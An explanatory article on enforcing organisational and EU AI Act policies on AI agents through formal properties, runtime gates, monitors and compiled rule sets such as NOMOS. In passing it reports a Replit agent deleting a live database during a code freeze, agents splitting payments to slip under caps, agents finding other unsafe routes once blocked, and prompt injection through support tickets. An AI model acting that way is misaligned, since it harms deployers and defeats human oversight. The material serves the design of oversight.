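# Governing deployed AI agents in organisations through properties that can be checked

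## What it means to check an agent against a policy

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, prepare reports and make payments. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work, as distinct from the developer that built the model. Deployers write policies on which records an agent may open, how much it may spend and when it has to ask a person first, roughly as they would for new staff. These policies are written in ordinary prose, and they constrain an agent only to the extent that a person or a program can tell whether the agent is following them.

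A tool call is an action on an outside system, such as a database query, a payment or an email. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's steps in one run. *Soteria* (2026), a framework for checking agents, stores the tool, the arguments the agent supplied and the result. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls much the same record an "execution path" and gives a typical example from customer service: retrieve a support ticket, look up the account, draft a response, check it against a policy, send it. The same agent may take a different path when given the same task again, and paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. An auditor can read a conventional workflow program once and know what it will do, but for an agent has to rely on traces or on a check that runs while the trace is still growing.

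In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), only 21% of 3,235 respondents reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The respondents, who ranged from directors to the C-suite in 24 countries, answered in August and September 2025. Among them, 23% said their company used agents at least moderately, and 74% expected it to within two years. The 21% probably overstates how common mature governance is, because respondents rated their own companies and Deloitte describes the sample as organisations "on the leading edge of AI". Newer surveys cover concerns more than practice. TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* mentions, without giving figures, a 2026 McKinsey survey in which governance concerns rank among the most common barriers to scaling AI. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large enterprises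 named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

### Telling an agent a rule and enforcing it

The easiest way to apply a policy is to paste it into the agent's instructions. In a conceptual paper that is partly the work of a company, Kyvvu, Kaptein and colleagues argue that this makes violations less likely but does not enforce the policy, because nothing blocks a forbidden call if the model makes one. The model may ignore or misread the instruction. An outsider may also override it by prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket, so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions.

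Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze", wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, recovered the data by hand, and Replit's chief executive then announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. The freeze depended on the agent's compliance, whereas the separation, if it holds, prevents an agent in development from reaching the live data, whatever the model outputs.

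Access control is the same kind of enforcement, since an agent without an email tool cannot send email. But ordinary permissions ignore earlier steps. A customer-service agent that needs the refund tool for small refunds can also use it for large ones, and its permission is the same whether or not a manager has agreed. To distinguish these cases, a deployer needs a gate, which is a check between the agent and its tools that allows or blocks each call before it runs. The gate must have access to the trace so far. The manager's agreement is then a precondition, something that must be true before the gate allows the call. Rules on sequences can be much more complex, as with the information barriers that banks keep between departments.

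A person usually gives this agreement through an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a governing mechanism can use. They doubt that it can be the whole mechanism, because a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as prompts accumulate.

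### A refund rule as a formula

A gate needs something more exact than a sentence of policy. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property of a program as a set of executions. For an agent, a property is the set of traces that the deployer permits, and every trace is either in the set or outside it. Formalisation means turning a sentence of policy into a property that a computer can evaluate.

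Take the sentence "refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval". Write $a_i$ for step $i$ of the trace, $\mathrm{refund}(o,x)$ for a refund of $x$ euros on order $o$, and $\mathrm{approve}(m,o,x)$ for person $m$'s approval of that refund. One formalisation is:

$$\forall i,o,x:\ \big(a_i=\mathrm{refund}(o,x)\wedge x>500\big)\rightarrow \exists j<i,\ \exists m:\ \big(a_j=\mathrm{approve}(m,o,x)\wedge \mathrm{manager}(m)\big)$$

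The formula means that whenever the agent refunds more than 500 euros on an order, a manager must have approved a refund of that amount on that order at an earlier step. This specifies what the original sentence left open, including when the approval must happen and which order and amount it must cover. A refund of exactly 500 euros needs no approval. The approval system itself must record the approval, because an agent's message that a manager agreed proves very little.

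Three short traces show how the formula behaves.

| Trace | Steps in order | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | Look up order 17; refund 300 euros on order 17 | True: no refund exceeds 500 euros |
| B | Look up order 18; manager approves 620 euros on order 18; refund 620 euros on order 18 | True: approval precedes the refund |
| C | Look up order 19; refund 620 euros on order 19; manager approves 620 euros on order 19 | False, from the second step onwards |

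Trace C violates the rule even though the manager eventually agreed. A deployer that accepts approval after the fact needs a different formula.

### Verification and validation

Now suppose the agent makes two refunds of 300 euros each on order 20. Neither refund exceeds 500 euros, so the formula is true, but the company has paid out 600 euros without any manager knowing. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a post by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes the same failure with larger sums. Under a cap of $1,000 per transaction, an agent pays $5,000 as five transfers of $1,000, and each one passes the check. This can happen without malice or a broken gate. An agent whose call for 600 euros has just failed may try a smaller amount.

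Verification means checking whether the agent satisfies the rule, and validation means checking whether the rule matches what the people who wrote the policy meant. The split refund passes verification but fails validation, so a better gate running the same formula would still allow it.

The obvious repair is to count. Let $S_i(o)$ be the total refunded on order $o$ up to and including step $i$, and require approval of at least that total whenever it exceeds 500 euros:

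$$\forall i,o,x:\ \big(a_i=\mathrm{refund}(o,x)\wedge S_i(o)>500\big)\rightarrow \exists j<i,\ \exists m,y:\ \big(a_j=\mathrm{approve}(m,o,y)\wedge y\ge S_i(o)\wedge \mathrm{manager}(m)\big)$$

The second refund of 300 euros now fails. So does using one approval for 620 euros to cover two refunds of 620 euros each, which the original formula allowed. Rules of this kind are practical to check. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a similar rule as a running example, a cap on the total an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A program can track this with one counter per recipient and day and a clock it can trust.

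But the repair raises new questions of validation. A customer with two orders can still receive 300 euros on each. If the two refunds happen in separate runs, they are recorded in separate traces, and a formula evaluated on each trace alone cannot add them up. The counter therefore has to be stored outside the agent and persist between runs. Conversely, a customer who honestly returns two items at 300 euros each now has to wait for a manager, which the company may not have wanted. The original sentence does not settle these questions, so the owner of the policy has to decide them.

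Engineers have long had this problem. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes the usual remedy, which is to derive consequences from the formula, run it on particular scenarios or build a prototype, and look for results that clash with the informal requirement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a preprint on binding agents to formal agreements, warns that every call in a travel booking could satisfy the agreed clauses while the resulting trip is unusable. It suggests software that drafts the clauses, explains them in ordinary language and searches for compliant cases that expose an unintended reading. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, could do that search for the refund rule. Given the original formula plus the conditions "total above 500 euros" and "no approval", it would return a case such as two refunds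 of 300 euros, but someone would have to suspect that totals mattered before adding the first condition.

Language models can write the formulas, which makes it more important to validate them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the right meaning. Few companies would use PDDL for refund rules, and this is only one benchmark, so the exact figures should not be given much weight. But a syntax check can miss such errors, because a translation can be valid syntax and still mean the wrong thing. Human review of translated rules is the common safeguard.

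### Safety, liveness and what a gate can enforce

The violation in trace C occurs at the second step, and nothing that happens later can undo it. This is characteristic of violations of a safety property, which informally stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider define this formally: if an execution $\sigma$ does not satisfy the property $P$, then it has a finite prefix $\sigma_i$ that no continuation $\beta$ can extend into an execution that satisfies $P$.

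$$\sigma\notin P\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, as in "every customer who asks for a refund gets an answer". Every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still be extended to satisfy the property, because the answer might come later.

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta\in P$$

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A typical example is "The agent waits for the manager and then pays the refund." Its safety part forbids paying before the manager approves, which would be a violation at a definite step, and its liveness part requires the agent to pay eventually.

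The distinction matters for enforcement. Schneider considers all mechanisms that watch a system's steps as they occur and halt the system when the next step would violate the policy. Such a mechanism evaluates one execution at a time, so it can enforce only properties. It cannot use information about future steps, and the run might stop at any moment, so once it rejects the beginning of an execution, it must also reject every continuation. It must reject an execution after finitely many steps if it rejects it at all. Together these conditions define a safety property, so such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

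Ray applies the result to gates on agents' tool calls. A gate cannot enforce the requirement "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". It cannot retract a payment that has gone out, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops compliant runs in which the confirmation would have followed. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation appeared could enforce the requirement, but a gate has to decide before each action and cannot buffer.

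Deployers can get around some of this by rephrasing. *VIGIL* (2026), a preprint that applies Schneider's approach to whole sequences of tool calls, lists the usual forms: an action needs a particular guard before it, an obligation must be met before some product is released, or certain data flows must never occur. In that style, "every complaint eventually gets a reply" becomes "the agent never closes a complaint before a reply has gone out". A gate can enforce this rule, but the agent can still leave the complaint open for ever. A deadline such as "a reply within 24 hours" is a safety property because it has a definite moment of violation, but a halting mechanism cannot enforce it, since the deadline can still pass after the monitor stops the program. Schneider gives a similar example, a maximum waiting time in seconds for a resource.

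An agent that does nothing satisfies the refund formula, so safety properties alone are a poor description of good service. The result also assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism and that every relevant action reaches it, and both assumptions are easy to get wrong in practice. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule holds only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including ones "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. For refunds, the list of ways to pay might include vouchers, account credits and manual bank transfers. An agent that can write and run code is even harder to cover, because it may create a route that nobody listed.

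### When to check, and the two ways to be wrong

Dantas and colleagues sort methods by when the check happens. A deployer can check the agent's plan before the run, each action just before it happens, or the trace after the run.

Checking an agent's plan can catch a problem before the agent does anything, and unlike a gate, it can take later steps into account. However, it requires a plan, and an agent that chooses each step based on what it has just read may depart from any plan. *Soteria* therefore verifies a plan first and then also blocks individual calls that violate the specification, keeping the verified plan available for recovery.

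The gate acts at the last moment when an action can still be prevented. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature enforcement strategy. It reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps.

A monitor is a system that reads an agent's trace and reports suspected violations after the run, though some monitors also work during it. A check after the run is too late to stop a refund, but it can use the complete record. If a policy requires the agent to reply eventually, the finished trace shows whether it did. Monitors can therefore at least reveal violations of obligations that no gate can enforce.

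Any of these checks can fail in two ways. The false negative rate is the share of violating actions that a check lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 50 violate the policy, and the gate has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2%. The gate stops 45 violations and misses 5. It also blocks 199 of the 9,950 permitted calls, so about four in five of the calls it blocks are permitted.

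Both error rates can be zero when measured against the refund formula, since comparing numbers and looking up an approval require no judgment, but every split refund is still a false negative when measured against the policy. A published error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured against the formula or the policy.

When a check involves judgment, reducing missed violations tends to increase false blocks. Ray applies a classical result from statistics showing that, for a given body of information and a tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. Going below it would require better information. The result assumes that blocking doesn't change the agent's later behaviour, but it often does, because a refusal changes what the model proposes next. Error rates from recorded traces may therefore be poor predictors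 of error rates once blocking is turned on. Dantas and colleagues describe one study of agents handling customer transactions in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The finding needs replication, but it is a good reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked calls.

### Clauses that resist formalisation

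Many policies contain a line like "treat customers fairly". A trace can record an amount to compare with 500 euros, but it records nothing that directly shows whether a customer was treated fairly. Ray discusses an easier case, a rule against emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. Checking the list is a lookup, but a classifier or language model has to judge whether the text contains personal information. It will sometimes be wrong, so the guarantee is only as reliable as its judgements. Fairness is even harder to check, because people may disagree about the right answers needed to measure the judge's errors.

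Some policies are hard to check even when they are stated precisely, because they depend on more than one trace. If fairness means that customers in similar positions get similar treatment, no single trace can violate it. Refusing one refund may look reasonable until someone compares it with forty similar requests that the agent granted. Schneider defines a policy as any condition on the whole set of executions, and calls it a property only if each execution passes or fails on its own. His example of a policy that is not a property is a restriction on information flow, because whether one value leaks another depends on what would have happened in other runs. A gate that judges one trace at a time cannot enforce such a policy exactly, but an auditor with many traces can at least look for patterns that suggest a violation.

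A deployer can separate out the parts of the policy that can be written as formulas: the agent never refuses a refund without recording a reason from a fixed list, and never closes a disputed case without a person's decision. Both are safety properties, and an agent could satisfy both while treating customers badly. The deployer needs a human or machine judge for the rest. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends testing such judges on borderline and adversarial examples, specifying what evidence they receive, and limiting repeated attempts to obtain a favourable verdict. The limit is important for agents because they can reword a refused request and resubmit it within seconds.

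## Which legal and corporate duties can be turned into checks

Laws mix exact and open-ended clauses just as company policies do, often within one sentence. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on deployers as well as on developers, whom it calls providers. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are either part of regulated products such as lifts and toys (Annex I) or stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not be high-risk, so the example here is an agent that screens job applications, which probably would be.

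The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, and several papers and articles from 2026 still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms both dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that replaces the model inside an existing agent will therefore need legal advice on whether the change is significant. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26.

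### Record-keeping: Article 12

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's published text, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article also sets minimum contents for the logs: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A program can check that every record contains these items.

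The article has no such list for a screening agent, so someone has to choose which events to log and judge whether they give enough traceability for the system's purpose. Suppose the company chooses the property "every tool call has a log entry with its time, arguments and result". A monitor that reads only the log cannot check this property, because it cannot detect calls that were never logged. The company has to test the log against a separate record, for example by comparing it with a month of rejection emails on the mail server.

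*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even good system logs don't fully satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For example, a log can show that a recruiter accepted an agent's shortlist without showing that the recruiter wrongly believed the agent had checked work permits. This reading of the law is debatable, since Article 12 refers only to "events", but an investigator would want to know what the recruiter believed.

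### Human oversight: Article 14

One part of *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, is almost a formula already. A deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.) Let $r$ be an identification, $\mathrm{act}(r)$ any action based on it and $\mathrm{confirm}(p,r)$ person $p$'s confirmation. Then:

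$$\forall i,r:\ a_i=\mathrm{act}(r)\rightarrow \exists j,k<i,\ \exists p\neq q:\ \big(a_j=\mathrm{confirm}(p,r)\wedge a_k=\mathrm{confirm}(q,r)\wedge \mathrm{qualified}(p)\wedge \mathrm{qualified}(q)\big)$$

A gate can count the confirmations and check that they came before the action. It can also look up $\mathrm{qualified}$ in a staff register, but an auditor has to test whether the register is accurate. "Separately" is harder to check. Software can hide one person's answer from the other, but it cannot establish that either looked carefully.

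The article's stop button requirement also has one part that can be checked and another that requires judgment. "After a stop signal, the agent makes no further tool call" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. But the system must also halt "in a safe state". A screening agent that stops halfway through a batch of rejection letters satisfies the safety property but leaves the remaining applicants without an answer. The company can rehearse stops on test runs, but someone has to decide which states are safe.

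Much of the rest of the article concerns what overseers understand. For instance, they must be able to interpret a system's output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A trace can't show whether an overseer is aware of the bias, but companies can count how often people override a system, and DLA Piper, a law firm, advises them to record and analyse these cases. However, a recruiter who overrides 1% of recommendations may be inattentive or working with an agent that is nearly always right. Planting a few applications with known errors would help to distinguish these two cases.

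### The deployer's own duties: Article 26

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out duties for the organisation that uses the system. Most of these duties have a part that a program can check, a part that an auditor can test and a part that requires judgement.

| Duty | Property of a trace or record | Test of the organisation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign competent human overseers | Every run has a named overseer | Ask overseers to handle a staged failure | Whether their training and support are sufficient |
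| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Required fields are present and current | Compare the data with the people the system will assess | What counts as "sufficiently representative" |
| Monitor, report risks and suspend use | No run starts after a suspension | Rehearse an incident and time the reports | When there is reason to suspect a risk |
| Keep logs for at least six months | No deletion within six months | Retrieve a log from five months ago | Whether the purpose calls for longer |
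| Inform workers before using the system at work | A dated notice precedes the first run | Ask workers whether they received it | Whether the notice was clear |
| Inform people subject to its decisions | A notice precedes each assessment | Sample applicants and ask what they were told | Whether they could understand it |

The suspension row shows that an automatic check can cover only a small part of a duty. Blocking an agent is easy once someone has declared a suspension, but the duty begins earlier, when the deployer has "reason to consider" that normal use may present a risk. An organisation that never reaches that conclusion will always pass the automatic check.

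The six-month rule for keeping logs sets a minimum. Other law, particularly data-protection law, may override it, and banks keep their logs under financial services rules. The legal department therefore has to supply the retention period before a retention check can run.

### From a legal sentence to a rule

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives a method for sorting duties into four layers: governance objectives, design-time constraints such as limited access, runtime controls that intervene while the agent works, and assurance, which includes audits and incident reviews. Koch designed the method for voluntary standards from ISO, the international standards body, and NIST, its American counterpart, but it also works for statutes.

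The method begins by extracting the objective and then writes each candidate control as a tuple:

$$\kappa=\langle a,x,r,\phi,\delta,\epsilon,o\rangle$$

Here $a$ is the actor, $x$ the type of action, $r$ the resource affected, $\phi$ the precondition, $\delta$ the decision (such as allow, deny or escalate), $\epsilon$ the evidence and $o$ the accountable owner. The duty to inform people subject to a system's decisions could be translated for the screening agent like this:

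| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Deployers must inform people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system that makes or assists decisions about them |
| Company objective | Every applicant learns that an AI system will assess the application before it does so |
| Control | A gate in front of the agent's scoring tool ($a$ = screening agent, $x$ = scoring, $r$ = applicant's file) |
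| Rule | Allow scoring only if the mail system has already delivered an approved notice to that applicant; otherwise deny ($\phi$ and $\delta$) |
| Evidence kept | The notice, the delivery record and the gate's decision ($\epsilon$), with the head of recruitment as owner ($o$) |

The article doesn't specify when the notice must be given, so "before scoring" is the company's choice. The check also replaces "inform" with "deliver", so a notice passes even if it is buried at the bottom of a long email or written in a language the applicant cannot read. This is a failure of validation or, in Koch's terms, of policy fidelity.

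Koch then scores each duty on six criteria to decide whether it belongs in a runtime check. The last two columns show how the criteria apply to the notice rule and to a requirement to rank applicants fairly.

| Criterion | A runtime check suits the duty if | Notice before scoring | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Prevention must come before the action | Yes | Partly; much unfairness shows only across many rankings |
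| Observability | A machine can read the necessary context beforehand | Yes | No |
| Determinacy | The policy can be a crisp rule | Yes | No |
| Judgement | The decision needs little social or ethical judgement | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Partly; the company can send the notice and rescore | Partly; the company can reconsider until it fills the post |
| Evidence | Logs show clearly what the control did | Yes | No |

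The criteria have no weights, so two reviewers could reach different totals, though they would probably agree on these two duties. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" both rate high. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly rates low, and Koch would handle it through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The spending limit's high rating needs some caution, because the agent could evade the limit by placing two orders of EUR 3,000, as with the split refund. Koch does say that an evaluation should check whether controls account for accumulated actions. The method comes from a position paper by an independent researcher, and nobody has yet shown that companies using it place their controls better.

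### Policy Cards

A company that translates dozens of duties needs somewhere to keep the results. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes one file per deployed agent, written in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The proposal comes from a company, Symbiotic Dynamics. The file has ten sections:

- `meta` and `scope` give the card's version, owner and dates, and the application and jurisdictions it covers.
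- `applicable_policies` and `references` point to the relevant laws, company policies and supporting documents.
- `controls` contains the rules on actions, with any time-limited exceptions.
- `obligations` lists things that must happen under given conditions, such as notices to users.
- `monitoring` and `kpis_thresholds` set out what to log, how long to keep it, performance targets and the failures that count as critical.
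- `change_management` covers approval of changes to the card.
- `assurance_mapping` links the card to legal frameworks and standards.

Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or require escalation to a person). In an example for a British payments agent, one rule allows payments of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70. Another escalates payments with higher risk scores, first payments of 1,000 or more to a new payee, and payments with a location mismatch. A third denies payments that fail identity or sanctions checks.

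These rules are precise, but they leave gaps and can conflict. A low-risk payment of 2,500 to a known payee matches none of them, and a payment of 100 with a location mismatch can match both "allow" and "escalate". Mavračić prints only some of the rules, so the full card may deal with both cases. However, the paper does not describe a search for gaps or conflicts among the checks run by its validator, the program that tests whether a card is well formed. A solver could do that search.

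The links to legal frameworks are short labels. The payments card has one for Article 72 of the AI Act, on monitoring systems after sale, and several for Annex IV, on technical documentation. A deployer would have to add labels for Articles 12, 14 and 26. The validator requires at least one label for each framework, but it cannot check whether a rule satisfies the clause behind the label. The payments card sets log retention at 90 days, which passes because the validator only compares that period with the 14-day review cycle. The AI Act may not apply to this agent, but a company that copied the card for an ordinary high-risk system would have a valid file with AI Act labels and a log retention period below the Act's six-month minimum.

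A card also doesn't block anything by itself. Mavračić leaves enforcement to gateways or similar software between the agent and its tools. The paper describes agents that read their own cards and check themselves, but without such software this is little different from pasting the policy into the agent's instructions. Even with it, the rules depend on values such as the risk score, which another system has to get right.

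### Ten principles and how checkable they are

Principles for managing the risks of agents could also be turned into checks. In May 2026, Singapore organised a scientific exchange that led to a research agenda and a companion report on agents. The report draws on the practices of leading developers and sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks. Some of these are much easier for a deployer to check than others.

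Least privilege, traceable identity and auditability are the easiest duties to turn into checks. A program can compare an agent's permissions with an approved list, confirm that each tool call carries the identity of the agent and the person it acts for, and look for missing fields in the logs. People still have to decide what belongs on the approved list.

Checking interruptibility, validated deployment, runtime assurance and adversarial resilience mostly requires exercises. The company can press the stop button, confirm that testing came before the release, send forbidden calls to the gate and attack the agent with prompt injections. Results for adversarial resilience are the least conclusive, because an agent that withstands fifty known attacks may fail against a new one.

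Legibility, human oversight and multi-agent stability are the hardest principles to check. Legibility depends on what a reader understands. Human oversight depends on whether reviewers notice problems, and some developers now delegate part of that work to AI systems. Instability among several agents may not appear in any one agent's trace, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 contain no principle equivalent to multi-agent stability.

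The companion report also describes some principles as better established, with tools that work together across companies, which makes shared standards easier. It describes others as still research topics, especially where they concern multi-agent systems and the supply chains behind agents. Responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, so a deployer may need information from its suppliers to check some principles.

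### Do checkable duties crowd out the others?

Managers tend to pay attention to the numbers that checks produce. A company might reach 100% on log retention and notices to applicants, and report this as compliance, while nobody examines whether the agent ranks applicants fairly. Human approval is particularly prone to this problem, because an approval is easy to log even when the reviewer barely looked. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

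Turning the difficult duties into numbers as well may make matters worse. Mavračić suggests that a card can include fairness thresholds and that a company can log and audit them like any other rule. Koch argues that fairness and proportionality lose much of their meaning when reduced to a fixed runtime rule. Koch's argument is stronger. A threshold can usefully flag a difference in outcomes between two groups, but it cannot determine which groups to compare or how much difference is acceptable, and staff may stop asking those questions once the threshold exists.

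Leaving every duty in prose does not protect the difficult ones either, since a vague duty with no owner is easy to neglect. Koch's method assigns a layer, a form of evidence and an accountable person even to duties that score low for runtime checking. For the fair ranking of suppliers, the evidence is a periodic audit report, a template for explanations and a register of exceptions. Automatic checks may also give reviewers more time for judgement by freeing them from comparing dates and amounts, although a company could just as easily cut reviewers instead.

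This answers the objection only if the company keeps funding the audits, and there is no field evidence yet on how often companies do. How they report results probably matters a great deal. A single figure such as "97% compliant" hides the duties that have no automatic check. Listing those duties, each with its owner and the date of its last review, lets readers see which ones have been neglected.

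## An airline's service rules compiled into automatic checks

Koch's method requires a person to translate every clause, and a company with a long policy may prefer to give that work to a language model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a whole policy document into rules for a gate. A language model does one step of the translation, and ordinary code then searches the result for rules that cannot work. The October 2026 preprint comes from Corners, which owns the system. Corners has published the rules it enforced but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders cannot rerun the gated experiments.

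The main experiments use τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a company's database. The test has 50 tasks for an airline, 114 for a shop and 114 for a telecoms company. An agent passes a task if the database ends in the right state and the conversation meets any further conditions. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids and the agent should refuse.

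The airline's policy contains two warnings that the booking system does not check certain rules, so an agent that breaks one of those rules may get no error message. Adding a gate takes little code. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a separate study, added its own gate to the airline tasks by replacing the single function that every tool call already passes through.

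### From a sentence to a rule

Each compiled rule in NOMOS has five parts:

$$r=(\mathrm{id},\ \mathrm{type},\ \mathrm{tools},\ \mathrm{predicate},\ \mathrm{clause})$$

The predicate is a named condition that the gate can evaluate as true or false, the tools are the ones the rule guards, and the clause is the original policy sentence. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its predicate becomes true. If the gate lacks a fact it needs to evaluate the predicate, a precondition keeps blocking the call, but a forbidden rule lets it through. The compiler therefore favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

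The language model can only choose predicates from a closed vocabulary, which has 34 entries for the three companies in τ²-bench. A person prepares this vocabulary once for each kind of business. Each entry includes code that evaluates the predicate, a list of any tools that can satisfy it, and a list of the arguments it reads. The compiler matches policy sentences to these entries and to tools.

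The compiler works in four passes. For the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" they go as follows:

| Pass | What happens | Result for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Code splits the policy into clauses and records the section of each | One clause |
| Extract | A language model completes "block when …" and names the tools | Block `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
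| Resolve | Code compares the candidate with the tools' specifications | The predicate and tool exist, and the tool takes the reservation number that the predicate needs |
| Materialise | Code writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection | Rule AIR-AUTO-FBD-03, of the forbidden type |

Only the Extract pass uses a language model. It runs five times, because the model's answers vary, and the compiler keeps the candidates that win a majority vote. The model can only write rules as "block when", and code determines from the condition which of the two types each rule is. When Yu and colleagues let an earlier version write rules freely, some were inverted and blocked the cases that the policy permits.

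Suppose a customer asks to move a basic economy booking to a later flight. The agent looks up the reservation, and the gate records the cabin from the result. When the agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, the predicate is true, so the gate blocks the call and returns an error containing the policy sentence. The agent can then explain the refusal or suggest something else. If the agent skipped the lookup, the change might go through, because the gate would have no cabin on record and a forbidden rule blocks a call only when its predicate is true.

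The gate accepts facts only from the fields of real tool results and the customer's own messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so it does not accept a false approval that the agent reports after a prompt injection. Each customer confirmation covers only one attempt. In one recorded run, the customer confirmed a booking, the call failed on a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent passed the customer to a human colleague. A customer would find that annoying, but a retry may differ from what the customer approved.

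### Defects in the extracted rules

The five extraction runs produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the shop rules. The defective rules named real tools but could not have worked properly.

| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rule guards the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
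| Rule demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Rule reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Rule needs a tool that the company does not have | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers "all tools" and nothing narrows it | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29** | **7** |
| Too few of the five runs produced the rule | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicate of another candidate | 42 | 45 |
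| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |

The compiler repaired five defective candidates in each column and sent them on to the vote, so they appear twice. Most of the fall from 79 to 10 is due to duplicates, as expected when the same question is asked five times. No candidate in either column referred to a tool that does not exist.

The worst defect came from a sensible clause. The shop's agent has to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past that point. Let $T$ be the set of tools that a rule guards, $\pi$ its predicate and $\mathrm{Enable}[\pi]$ the set of tools that can satisfy the predicate. The repair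 is one subtraction:

$$T \leftarrow T\setminus \mathrm{Enable}[\pi]$$

The repaired rule guards ten tools and leaves the two lookups free.

To test the effect of these checks, Yu and colleagues froze a separate pool of candidates and compiled it with every check turned off. This produced 14 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop, of which 8 and 3 respectively could never function. With the checks on, neither set contained such a rule.

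Rules from a stronger model still need checking. Six of the 91 candidate rules from a frontier model read arguments that their tools did not have. Another of its rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, but the airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call. It passed compilation, and the gate dropped it only after repeating some of the checks when loading the file.

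### A bad rule that only old transcripts revealed

In the telecoms setting, which Yu and colleagues used for development, agents must "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because the tool existed, the arguments matched and the rule could be satisfied.

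Yu and colleagues caught the problem by replaying the rule over transcripts of an agent that had worked without a gate. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, they counted the calls the rule would have refused in runs that the agent went on to pass. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. It also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair is to detach the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the phone line tool.

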